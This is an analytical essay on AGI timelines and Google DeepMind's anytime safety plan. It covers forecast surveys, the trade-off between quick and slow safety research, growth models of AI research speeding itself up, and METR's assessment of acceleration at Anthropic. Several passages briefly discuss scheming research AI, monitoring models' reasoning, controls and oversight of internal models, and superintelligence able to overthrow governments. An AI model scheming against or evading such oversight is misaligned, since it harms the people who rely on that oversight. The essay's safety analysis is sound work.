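AI has advanced in mathematics faster than most experts expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026.

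This doesn't mean we should move every forecast earlier by the same amount. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. Some prominent forecasts even predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

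Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic would bring superintelligence forward to around the end of 2028. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but its error was much smaller than that of the surveys of researchers, which underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics.

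### Earlier dates, but not much more certainty

The forecasts have moved earlier, but whether they have become more certain depends on how one measures certainty. In 2020, Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 16 years away, and a 50% chance by 2052, 32 years away. In 2022, Cotra put the same two chances at 8 and 18 years away. The gap between the two dates shrank from 16 years to 10, but the later date was still about twice as far away as the earlier one, so the forecast had not become more certain in proportion to the time left.

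Forecasts have also diverged. In 2022, the median in the survey of researchers was 38 years away, about twice as far as Cotra's. In late 2026, the AI Futures Project expected superhuman AI researchers in about a year, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected their version of AGI in 24 years. Different definitions explain part of this gap, but the forecasts don't appear to be converging.

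Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Relying on one expert would therefore still leave much of the uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project is more confident than most, but its forecasts have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI researchers before 2029. By November, the whole group thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues admit that even their most aggressive August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now believed was happening. Their new methods mostly point to dates between early 2027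 and mid-2028, but several rely on the same recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Shah and colleagues' assumption has therefore held up well. An early date is easier to believe than it was when they wrote in April 2025, and a date in the 2040s is still plausible.

### Being ready at any time

Shah and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with an "anytime" approach. In computer science, an anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer, and its answers get better the longer it runs. An anytime safety plan would likewise give a developer something to use whenever dangerous AI arrived, and would improve if the developer had more time.

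This means choosing measures that fit into how developers already train and run models. A developer can add a monitor to an existing model, restrict its access to tools, or include new examples in its post-training. None of this requires a new kind of AI. Developers can also test these measures on current models, so they find out early which ones work.

Only part of the plan meets this aim so far. A developer could put a simple monitor in place within weeks. Amplified oversight of superhuman work is still an unfinished research project, so it couldn't be used in an emergency now, even if it would fit easily into training once it worked. Some ordinary measures are also slow to put in place. To protect a model's weights from theft, Shah and colleagues want to limit how many people can access them on their own, which means building new interfaces that let researchers do their normal work without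 that access.

The approach also leaves out the slow research that Shah and colleagues recommend as a hedge, such as agent foundations and formal methods. They think it is appropriate for a company building frontier AI to focus on near-term methods.

Mowshowitz objects that this would be a major mistake if everyone did it. Google doesn't have to do everything, but he doubts that others will do the rest. He thinks universities, which seem the natural place for slow and risky research, are too slow, short of resources, averse to risk and unaware of how fast AI is moving. Independent researchers mostly depend on charities that fund AI safety, which have limited money. Google can afford to employ people for years without results, so he considers it a good place for such work.

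Albanie partly addressed this when he told Filan that Google DeepMind's portfolio still contained a range of approaches because the date was uncertain, although some of them would make little sense if progress were very fast. But that range doesn't guarantee that anyone is working on the approaches the plan leaves out. If each company expects someone else to fund agent foundations, very few people will work on it.

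### Dividing effort between quick and slow research

A simple example shows how the date affects the choice. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer can fund one of two projects. A quick project reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points whenever AGI arrives. A slow project reduces it by 40 points if it finishes before AGI arrives, and does nothing otherwise. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives before the slow project finishes. The slow project's expected benefit is 40 × (1 − p) points, so it is the better choice if:

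40 × (1 − p) > 10, which means p < 75%

The developer should choose the slow project unless early arrival is more than 75% likely. People who disagree about the date may therefore still agree about what to do. Someone who puts the chance of early arrival at 20% expects 32 points from the slow project, and someone who puts it at 60% expects 16, but both should prefer the slow project to the quick one.

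If the slow project would finish in 2039, it is the better choice by a wide margin on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, which put the chance of AGI by then at about 20%. It would also be the better choice for anyone who shared Erdil's median of 2040. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will surpass the top experts in every field by 2030, the slow project would be worth at most 4 points.

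The slow project might also fail even if it had enough time, as ambitious research often does. With a 50% chance of success, its benefit falls to 20 × (1 − p), so it is the better choice only if p is below 50%. With a 25% chance of success, it can't beat the quick project, whatever the value of p.

A real developer doesn't have to choose only one. The first few researchers on a problem usually take the most promising ideas, and each additional researcher achieves less. Suppose each project's benefit grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so a quarter of the developer's effort gets half the full benefit. If the developer puts a share x into quick work, the total benefit is:

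10 × √x + 40 × (1 − p) × √(1 − x)

The best share for quick work is then 10² / (10² + (40 × (1 − p))²). The table gives the results in points of risk reduction.

| Chance of early arrival | All quick | All slow | Even split | Best mix | Share of best mix that is quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 32 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 9% |
| 50% | 10 | 20 | 21.2 | 22.4 | 20% |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 50% |
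| 90% | 10 | 4 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 86% |

A mixture beats either extreme in every row. An even split gets at least 88% of the best result in all four rows, so a developer who can't tell whether the chance of early arrival is 20% or 90% can still choose a reasonable plan.

The split between quick and slow work across the whole field matters most, because researchers elsewhere take promising ideas too. If the chance of early arrival were 50% and 90% of all safety researchers were doing quick work, one more researcher would reduce risk about six times as much by joining the slow project as by doing quick work. This is a good reason to take Mowshowitz's objection seriously. It would lose its force if many other people were already doing slow research, or if slow research had little chance of success.

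### Which work to do first

The example assumes that quick and slow projects must both start immediately. Some work is better left until later, as Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People who work on a danger long before it arrives can't see its details, which Ord calls nearsightedness, so they may solve the wrong problem. But early work has advantages when it changes the direction of a field, improves the workers' skills, or brings more people in. Ten researchers who each train several others may achieve more than ten who start designing safeguards for a system nobody understands yet.

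On this view, a developer should train people and influence the field's direction early, and wait to work on specific systems until those systems are closer. Shah and colleagues reason similarly when they defer work on risks that depend on capabilities nobody can foresee.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) adds an argument for giving early dates extra weight. If AGI arrives late, many more people will probably have worked on safety by then, so one more researcher today will make little difference to the total. If it arrives soon, today's researchers are the only ones who can help. A year of work now is therefore worth more if AGI arrives early, and it can make sense to prepare for an early arrival even if it is unlikely.

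This weakens the case for slow research, but how much depends on why the research is slow. If a theory of goal-directed systems needs a hundred people's work, a larger field could start in ten years and still finish quickly. But if the theory takes 15 years because each result depends on the one before, someone has to start early, since people who join later can't make up the lost time. AI that could do the research might shorten even that kind of project, which is another reason to wait, but waiting for it makes the research depend on having a trustworthy AI first.

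### If the date were known to be near

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) what companies would do if AI could replace their best researchers by 2027. At a minimum, he argued, they would need to keep attackers from stealing the model's weights and ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially wasn't scheming. For the second, he favoured keeping models' reasoning readable, monitoring it much better, and preparing controls that would still work if the reasoning became unreadable.

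These measures fit well with Google DeepMind's plan, but a known early date would change the order of work. Security would come first because it takes a long time to build and a stolen model can't be recalled. Researchers would drop most projects they couldn't finish in time, but keep any that would be useful half done or that AI could complete. Google DeepMind would also have to address some of the risks it has deferred, because it could no longer count on more time to study them.

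Delaying AGI would also be more valuable if it were likely to arrive early. In the example above, the slow project is worth only 4 points if the chance of early arrival is 90%. A delay that reduced this chance to 60% would raise the slow project's value to 16 points, more than the quick project could ever provide. Developers and governments partly control the arrival date, though Shah and colleagues plan as if it were outside a developer's control.

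Based on their own forecast, Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align superhuman AI researchers. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that if nobody slowed down, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which is consistent with his later dates. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 a little below 50%, says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year.

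### If the date were known to be far away

If developers knew that AGI was 20 years away, slow research would deserve far more of their effort. In the example, its best share of effort rises to 94% if the chance of early arrival is zero. Work on agent foundations and formal methods would have time to recover from failures and mature. Developers could wait for more evidence before building expensive defences, and society could develop the norms and institutions that Shah and colleagues say a company can't create alone. There would also be less reason to hand the hardest part of alignment to AI systems that people don't fully trust.

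Some quick work, such as security and monitoring, would still be necessary if AGI arrived late, because an AI that can break into computer systems is dangerous even if it can't do most people's jobs. Researchers also learn from using safeguards on real systems. But a method designed for the training pipeline of 2026 might be obsolete by 2046, and would then be a poor use of effort unless it had helped with present risks or taught researchers something general.

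Nobody will know the arrival date for certain, so a plan needs a fallback for both an early and a late arrival. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it depends on having more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. A company that moved all its researchers to emergency work might get through 2027 safely but have nobody working on the problems of 2035.

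## Could AI research speed itself up?

Most forecasters who expect very capable AI soon think AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Shah and colleagues call this feedback loop plausible, based on research into economic growth.

### How the loop works

A researcher at an AI company thinks of a better training method, writes code to test it, runs an experiment and decides what to try next. AI does a growing share of this work, especially the coding. If AI helps the company find a better method sooner, the company gets more capability from the same chips. It can train a smarter model or run more copies of an existing one. It then uses the improved AI for the next round of research.

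Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could lead to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement, and says that it hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, notes that people use the term in very different ways. Some use it whenever a model's capabilities contribute to further improvements, which already happens. Others use it only when this feedback is above a certain strength.

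The feedback loop stays weak while people still do an essential part of the work. Suppose AI finishes 90% of a research project instantly, but people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. The project takes a tenth of the time it used to, and making the AI faster won't shorten it any further.

Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips to improve it further. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. No single company had to speed up, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. This loop is slower than one in software alone because more chips require factories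 and power stations, which take years to build. A software loop could go much faster because better software can run on the chips a company already has.

### A model of the loop

Shah and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

- **A** is the level of technology. Here it means how much capability AI software gets out of a fixed amount of computation. The left side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of A.
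- **I** is the research input, the amount of research labour at work.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.
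- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The research input is then proportional to A, so I = cA, where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Substituting this into the equation gives:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

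Each doubling of A now adds researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The ratio r = λ/β is known as the returns to research. Growth speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with β = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

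| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the first 10 doublings | Time for the next 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.12 | 18 years | 58 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 1.5 years |

When r is 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

12 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 93 months

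Taken literally, the equation therefore predicts unbounded growth in less than eight years, but no real system could follow it that far. The 44th doubling would take less than a day, and by then the software would already be almost nine trillion times as efficient as at the start. Well before that, researchers would run out of large improvements to find or have to wait for training runs to finish. In the model, β would then rise or λ would fall, so r could start above 1 and later drop below it. The equation is useful for judging whether research would speed up at first, but not for predicting where the process would end.

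### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research went into it. Ege Erdil, who gave one of the later forecasts in the previous section, did this with colleagues in 2024 for several kinds of software. For computer chess, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is only about 1.1 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so the true value could easily be above it. Some of their estimates for other software were above 1, with wide margins of error.

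It isn't clear how well any of these fields represents frontier AI. Chess programs are built for one narrow task, while a general model can improve in many more ways. Historical estimates can also overstate how much progress came from researchers' work. If a field's researchers had more computation every year, part of the improvement would have happened without any extra labour. An AI company with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't benefit from that growth in computation.

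### Experiments need computation

The main objection to the idea that AI research could speed itself up is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. A million AI researchers with only as many chips as a thousand human researchers would have many more ideas but couldn't test many more of them.

The model can include this if research input depends on both labour (L) and computation for experiments (E):

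I = L^α · E^(1 − α)

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. If labour and computation matter equally, α is 0.5, and four times the labour with the same computation only doubles the research input. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, labour (L) grows with A but computation (E) doesn't. Research then speeds up only if αr > 1, so with α at 0.5, r would have to be above 2 instead of 1.

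Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient too. If each experiment needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many. If experimental efficiency kept pace with A, the effective value of E would grow as well, and the threshold would return to r = 1. Forethought also raises a second obstacle, that training a new generation of AI could take months, and replies that more efficient training would shorten the runs. It concludes that both obstacles would slow progress but wouldn't necessarily prevent it from accelerating.

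The reply works best if small experiments predict the results of large ones. But some algorithms may show their advantage only at very large scale, and researchers would then have to test them in runs close to the size of the largest ones.

Computation could also be a strict bottleneck, so that beyond some point extra labour achieves nothing. Thomas Kwa of METR applied this idea to the amount of code that researchers write. If researchers split their time equally between coding and other work, and every result needs both in fixed proportions, then making coding instantaneous would let them do twice as much of the other work. They would therefore have a use for only twice as much code.

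Drawing on OpenAI's internal data, Grendel1209 (2026) reports in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, and that lines of code per contributor, read naively, would suggest research staff had become eight times as productive. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This could happen if experiments were limited by computation and much of the new code added little. Researchers could also have been running larger or better experiments instead of more of them. Grendel1209 takes the data as evidence that AI can't be speeding up research as much as METR had estimated for Anthropic two weeks earlier.

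### METR's study of Anthropic

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent the eleven weeks to 29 October studying Anthropic from the inside. They interviewed about 15 employees and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on training computation, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI had sped up its work, and its forecasts for a future model.

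*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes limits on METR's access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each unreleased model to when most Anthropic employees could use it, then compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. In the main analysis, they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's own estimate had been about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added.

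| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | 1.7 |
| Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR suggests the figure may be lower with all developers included because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks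 than other companies' models.

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence other than AECI, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear criteria for success.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed by October 2026. Its subjective guess was about 80%. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very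 loose evidence.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and its analysis of several bottlenecks behind its tentative finding that nothing obvious would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Because Anthropic has released many of the models, outsiders can check the rise in benchmark scores at least roughly, but they can't check what caused it, so they can't tell whether AI is speeding up its own development.

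### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. To double total progress from two units to four while computation still contributes one, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas case above, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

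Ideas also get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Staying at the new pace therefore takes more and more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that each researcher would have to do about ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people probably wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams are harder to coordinate.

Cotra's figure is surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, but this agreement is weak evidence for the figure. The staff were guessing, and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration. If it didn't, AI could be speeding up researchers by much less than a factor of ten.

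### Was it reinforcement learning instead?

The writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. Across the industry, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. nostalgebraist attributes this to a speedup at OpenAI, which overtook the other companies and so determined the trend for the frontier. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until about a year later, in late 2025, when their scores also started rising about twice as fast.

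The usual explanation for OpenAI's speed-up is that it had learned to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI with doing the research, because the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speed-up shouldn't have the same cause. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it originally did, but it isn't moving that fast.

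This objection is serious because a new training method can raise the rate of progress without starting a loop. OpenAI's scores rose in a roughly straight line after its trend broke. A new training method would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, because the earlier period then contains OpenAI's fast progress and the later period looks less unusual.

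The objection is compatible with much of METR's account, since METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. The two accounts differ on why progress was still so fast a year later. METR's reasons are redacted, and so is at least one competing explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that an Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes favoured a factor other than AI, which Anthropic blacked out.

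dprkay also tried fitting other lines to METR's chart. Part of the rise could be a single jump that came with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. If one allows for the jump, progress still speeds up, but by a factor of 1.63. If the change of pace comes ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to make use of it, the factor is 1.69. dprkay thinks the pace may have been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. A gradual rise of that kind would fit a feedback loop better than a single change of method, but the scores are too uncertain to distinguish between them.

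Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't easily explain the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. But OpenAI may only have been catching up, and its figures aren't evidence about the cause at Anthropic.

Scores over the next year should help show what caused the break. If it was reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line, or slow down once this training takes up most of the budget. If AI is increasingly doing the research, the scores should accelerate even without faster growth in computation or hiring.

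### Benchmarks and real research

Another reason for doubt is that AI may be much better at benchmark tasks than at the work researchers actually do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The comparison uses the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The length extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times what OpenAI's AI could handle in its real work, and 41 times for Google.

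A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks that AI can manage doubled every six months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about two and a half years. By Naam's account, real task length is falling further behind the forecasts, because OpenAI's grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. This is evidence that full automation of research is further away than benchmarks suggest. AI could still speed up research a lot before then, since researchers can hand over many short tasks and do the longer ones themselves.

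### Does this make an intelligence explosion more likely?

AI could automate AI research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that METR's findings clearly make early automation more likely but provide less evidence about whether an explosion would follow. That depends on whether the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed amount of computation. Davidson breaks this loop into three links.

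**From better AI to more research labour.** If METR is right, useful research labour grew very quickly while AI capability advanced by an amount that would have taken about two years at the old pace. Davidson now thinks the link between capability and research labour is much stronger than he previously thought.

A shortage of computation could limit how much extra labour adds to total research effort. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training computation didn't grow any faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But a shortage of computation could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to test that. Davidson makes only a minor revision on this point.

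**From more effort to better AI.** Some recent progress may have happened because improvements were easier to find than expected. If so, a given amount of research achieves more, which is why Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger too.

He adds that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise their view of the third link more. If progress doubled without much extra labour, each unit of research must have achieved more, unless hiring or computation for experiments also sped up. This argument is weaker if nostalgebraist is right. A company can adopt large-scale reinforcement learning only once, so a burst of progress from doing so is weak evidence of how productive later research will be.

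Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is now more likely but "could still go either way". He is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. Erdil and Kokotajlo told Patel that they still disagree about how likely an explosion is before 2029, but they agree that even Erdil's estimate of 20% is high enough to require a serious plan. Shah and colleagues' argument requires only that accelerating improvement be plausible, and the evidence from 2026 supports that.

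### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2 times and it considered more than 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's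 models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Later that month, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

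The word "expect" in the policy matters because a doubling would be hard to prove. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a company that waited for proof could argue for months that the doubling hadn't happened. A threshold that covers expectations lets the company act earlier, but it also gives the company more discretion, since outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind its expectations.

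Full automation would be a poor threshold because AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the risk, while people were still doing part of the work. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

### If the loop is strong

A strong loop would leave less and less time for every safety measure that runs at human speed. Suppose r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 12 months, and testing a new model thoroughly takes three months. At first, the software would improve by only a fraction of a doubling during the tests. By the 20th doubling, which takes less than a month, the software would double more than three times before the tests were finished, so the results would describe a system that the company had already replaced several times.

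Shah and colleagues therefore expect AI to take on more of the safety work too. They say developers could adapt their plan to build an AI that can do safety research, though this isn't the plan's primary aim. A plan for a strong feedback loop would have to make building such an AI a central aim and start early, because handing safety work to AI has to succeed before the fastest progress begins. Forethought also recommends watching for early signs of acceleration and putting robust safeguards in place before automating AI research.

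It may be hard for AI to speed up safety research as much as capability research, because so much safety work can't be checked automatically. For example, AI might make researchers ten times as fast at improving a benchmark score but only twice as fast at deciding whether a model is trustworthy. Developers could partly make up for this by giving safety researchers a larger share of the computation. If capability research is limited by how many experiments it can run, moving chips to safety would also slow capability research down. Doing so would put a company in a race at a disadvantage.

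Safeguards would also have to cover models that the public never sees. A company can use a new model for research as soon as it exists, and that model may help build its successor before anyone outside the company knows about it. Brinsa calls the time between an internal advance and its disclosure "the window in which oversight either happens or doesn't." Monitoring, access limits and outside review would have to begin with internal use, because starting at public release would miss the models that were speeding up the research.

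### If the loop is weak

If AI speeds up research only moderately, safety researchers can keep doing most of the difficult work themselves. Developers wouldn't have to quickly hand that work over to systems they don't fully trust, or prepare to respond to new dangers within days. They could test each generation of AI systems without rushing, and more long research projects would finish in time.

People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how much of this preparation to do. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. To make such disagreements concrete, Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old pace, fields like batteries and robotics would make each year once AI did all their intellectual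 work. The answer could be low even with a strong software loop, because these fields also need factories and physical experiments.

However, an r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress. Suppose AI suddenly multiplies the research input by ten when r is 0.83 and computation isn't a bottleneck. Progress becomes nearly seven times as fast (10^0.83), so the first doubling takes less than two months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes longer, but the 18th is the first to take more than a year. The first 17 take about seven and a half years in total, compared with 17 years at the old pace. Davidson similarly expects automation to make progress much faster, even if progress never accelerates further. A developer that concluded the loop was weak could drop its preparations for an explosion, but would still need safeguards that could keep up with several years of unusually fast progress.

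## Does capability rise smoothly with compute and research effort?

A fast feedback loop is easier to handle if each increase in computation or research brings only a modest gain in capability, because developers can then extrapolate from the systems they already have. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capability won't make large jumps while the inputs to it rise fairly gradually. Their plan would probably fail if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem with such a system.

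### What counts as a jump

The word "approximate" allows some jumps, as long as they aren't too large, too frequent or too general. A small jump may stay within the safety margin the developer left when testing its safeguards. If jumps are rare, the developer has time to work out why its forecast failed before the next one. And a jump in one skill, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't invalidate forecasts about other skills. The plan is at risk if a new model is suddenly much better at nearly everything, or if every new model makes another unexpected jump.

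The assumption concerns inputs, not time. The speed of progress in calendar time depends on two things:

capability gained per year = capability gained per doubling of inputs × doublings of inputs per year

Approximate continuity limits how much capability each doubling of inputs adds, however quickly the doublings come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling adds 5 points on some scale of general capability. If inputs double twice a year, capability rises by 10 points a year. If automated research makes inputs double 20 times a year, capability rises by 100 points a year, but the assumption still holds because each doubling adds the same 5 points. It would fail if the next doubling added 50 points, even if that doubling took ten years.

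Developers train separate models, so their inputs rise in steps. If the next training run is ten times as large as the last, the developer gets no full-sized model in between. If capability rises steeply with inputs, one model can therefore be much more capable than the last, even when the curve is smooth.

### Jumps in other technologies

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. Shah and colleagues cite an investigation by Katja Grace and colleagues, who searched for inventions that abruptly advanced some measure of performance. They found ten clear cases in which the jump equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the nuclear bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. Grace and colleagues looked for likely candidates, so jumps of this size should be even rarer among technologies in general.

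However, they measured jumps against time, while the plan depends on jumps relative to inputs. The Manhattan Project grew to more than 100,000 workers within a few years, so the bomb arrived suddenly partly because the effort had risen suddenly. But there was also a physical threshold, because a nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. No amount of work on chemical explosives would have reached even a tenth of the bomb's power per kilogram. The history of technology is a good reason to think a jump in AI is unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether AI has such a threshold.

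### Forecasting scores from computation

Language models provide more direct evidence. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), by David Owen of Epoch AI, examines how well training computation predicts benchmark scores. Shah and colleagues cite it for the finding that a forecaster can predict aggregate scores to within about 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computation. The average error was about 6 points for the combined score on a collection of hard tasks, and about 18 points for individual tasks.

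An error of 20 points is large if a safeguard depends on the forecast. A developer who expects the next model to score 50% on a test of hacking skill might get a model that scores 70%. Most thresholds for dangerous capabilities concern a particular skill, where the forecast error is 18 points, rather than the average, where it is 6.

Shah and colleagues also cite Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024), who compared about 100 publicly available models across many benchmarks. A single general factor explained most of the differences between the models, and it rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation across a 100,000-fold range. Models that were better at mathematics also tended to be better at programming and at answering factual questions. If this pattern holds, a developer can forecast many abilities from one curve. But a jump in the general factor would also raise many abilities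 at once, and the plan is least able to handle that kind of jump.

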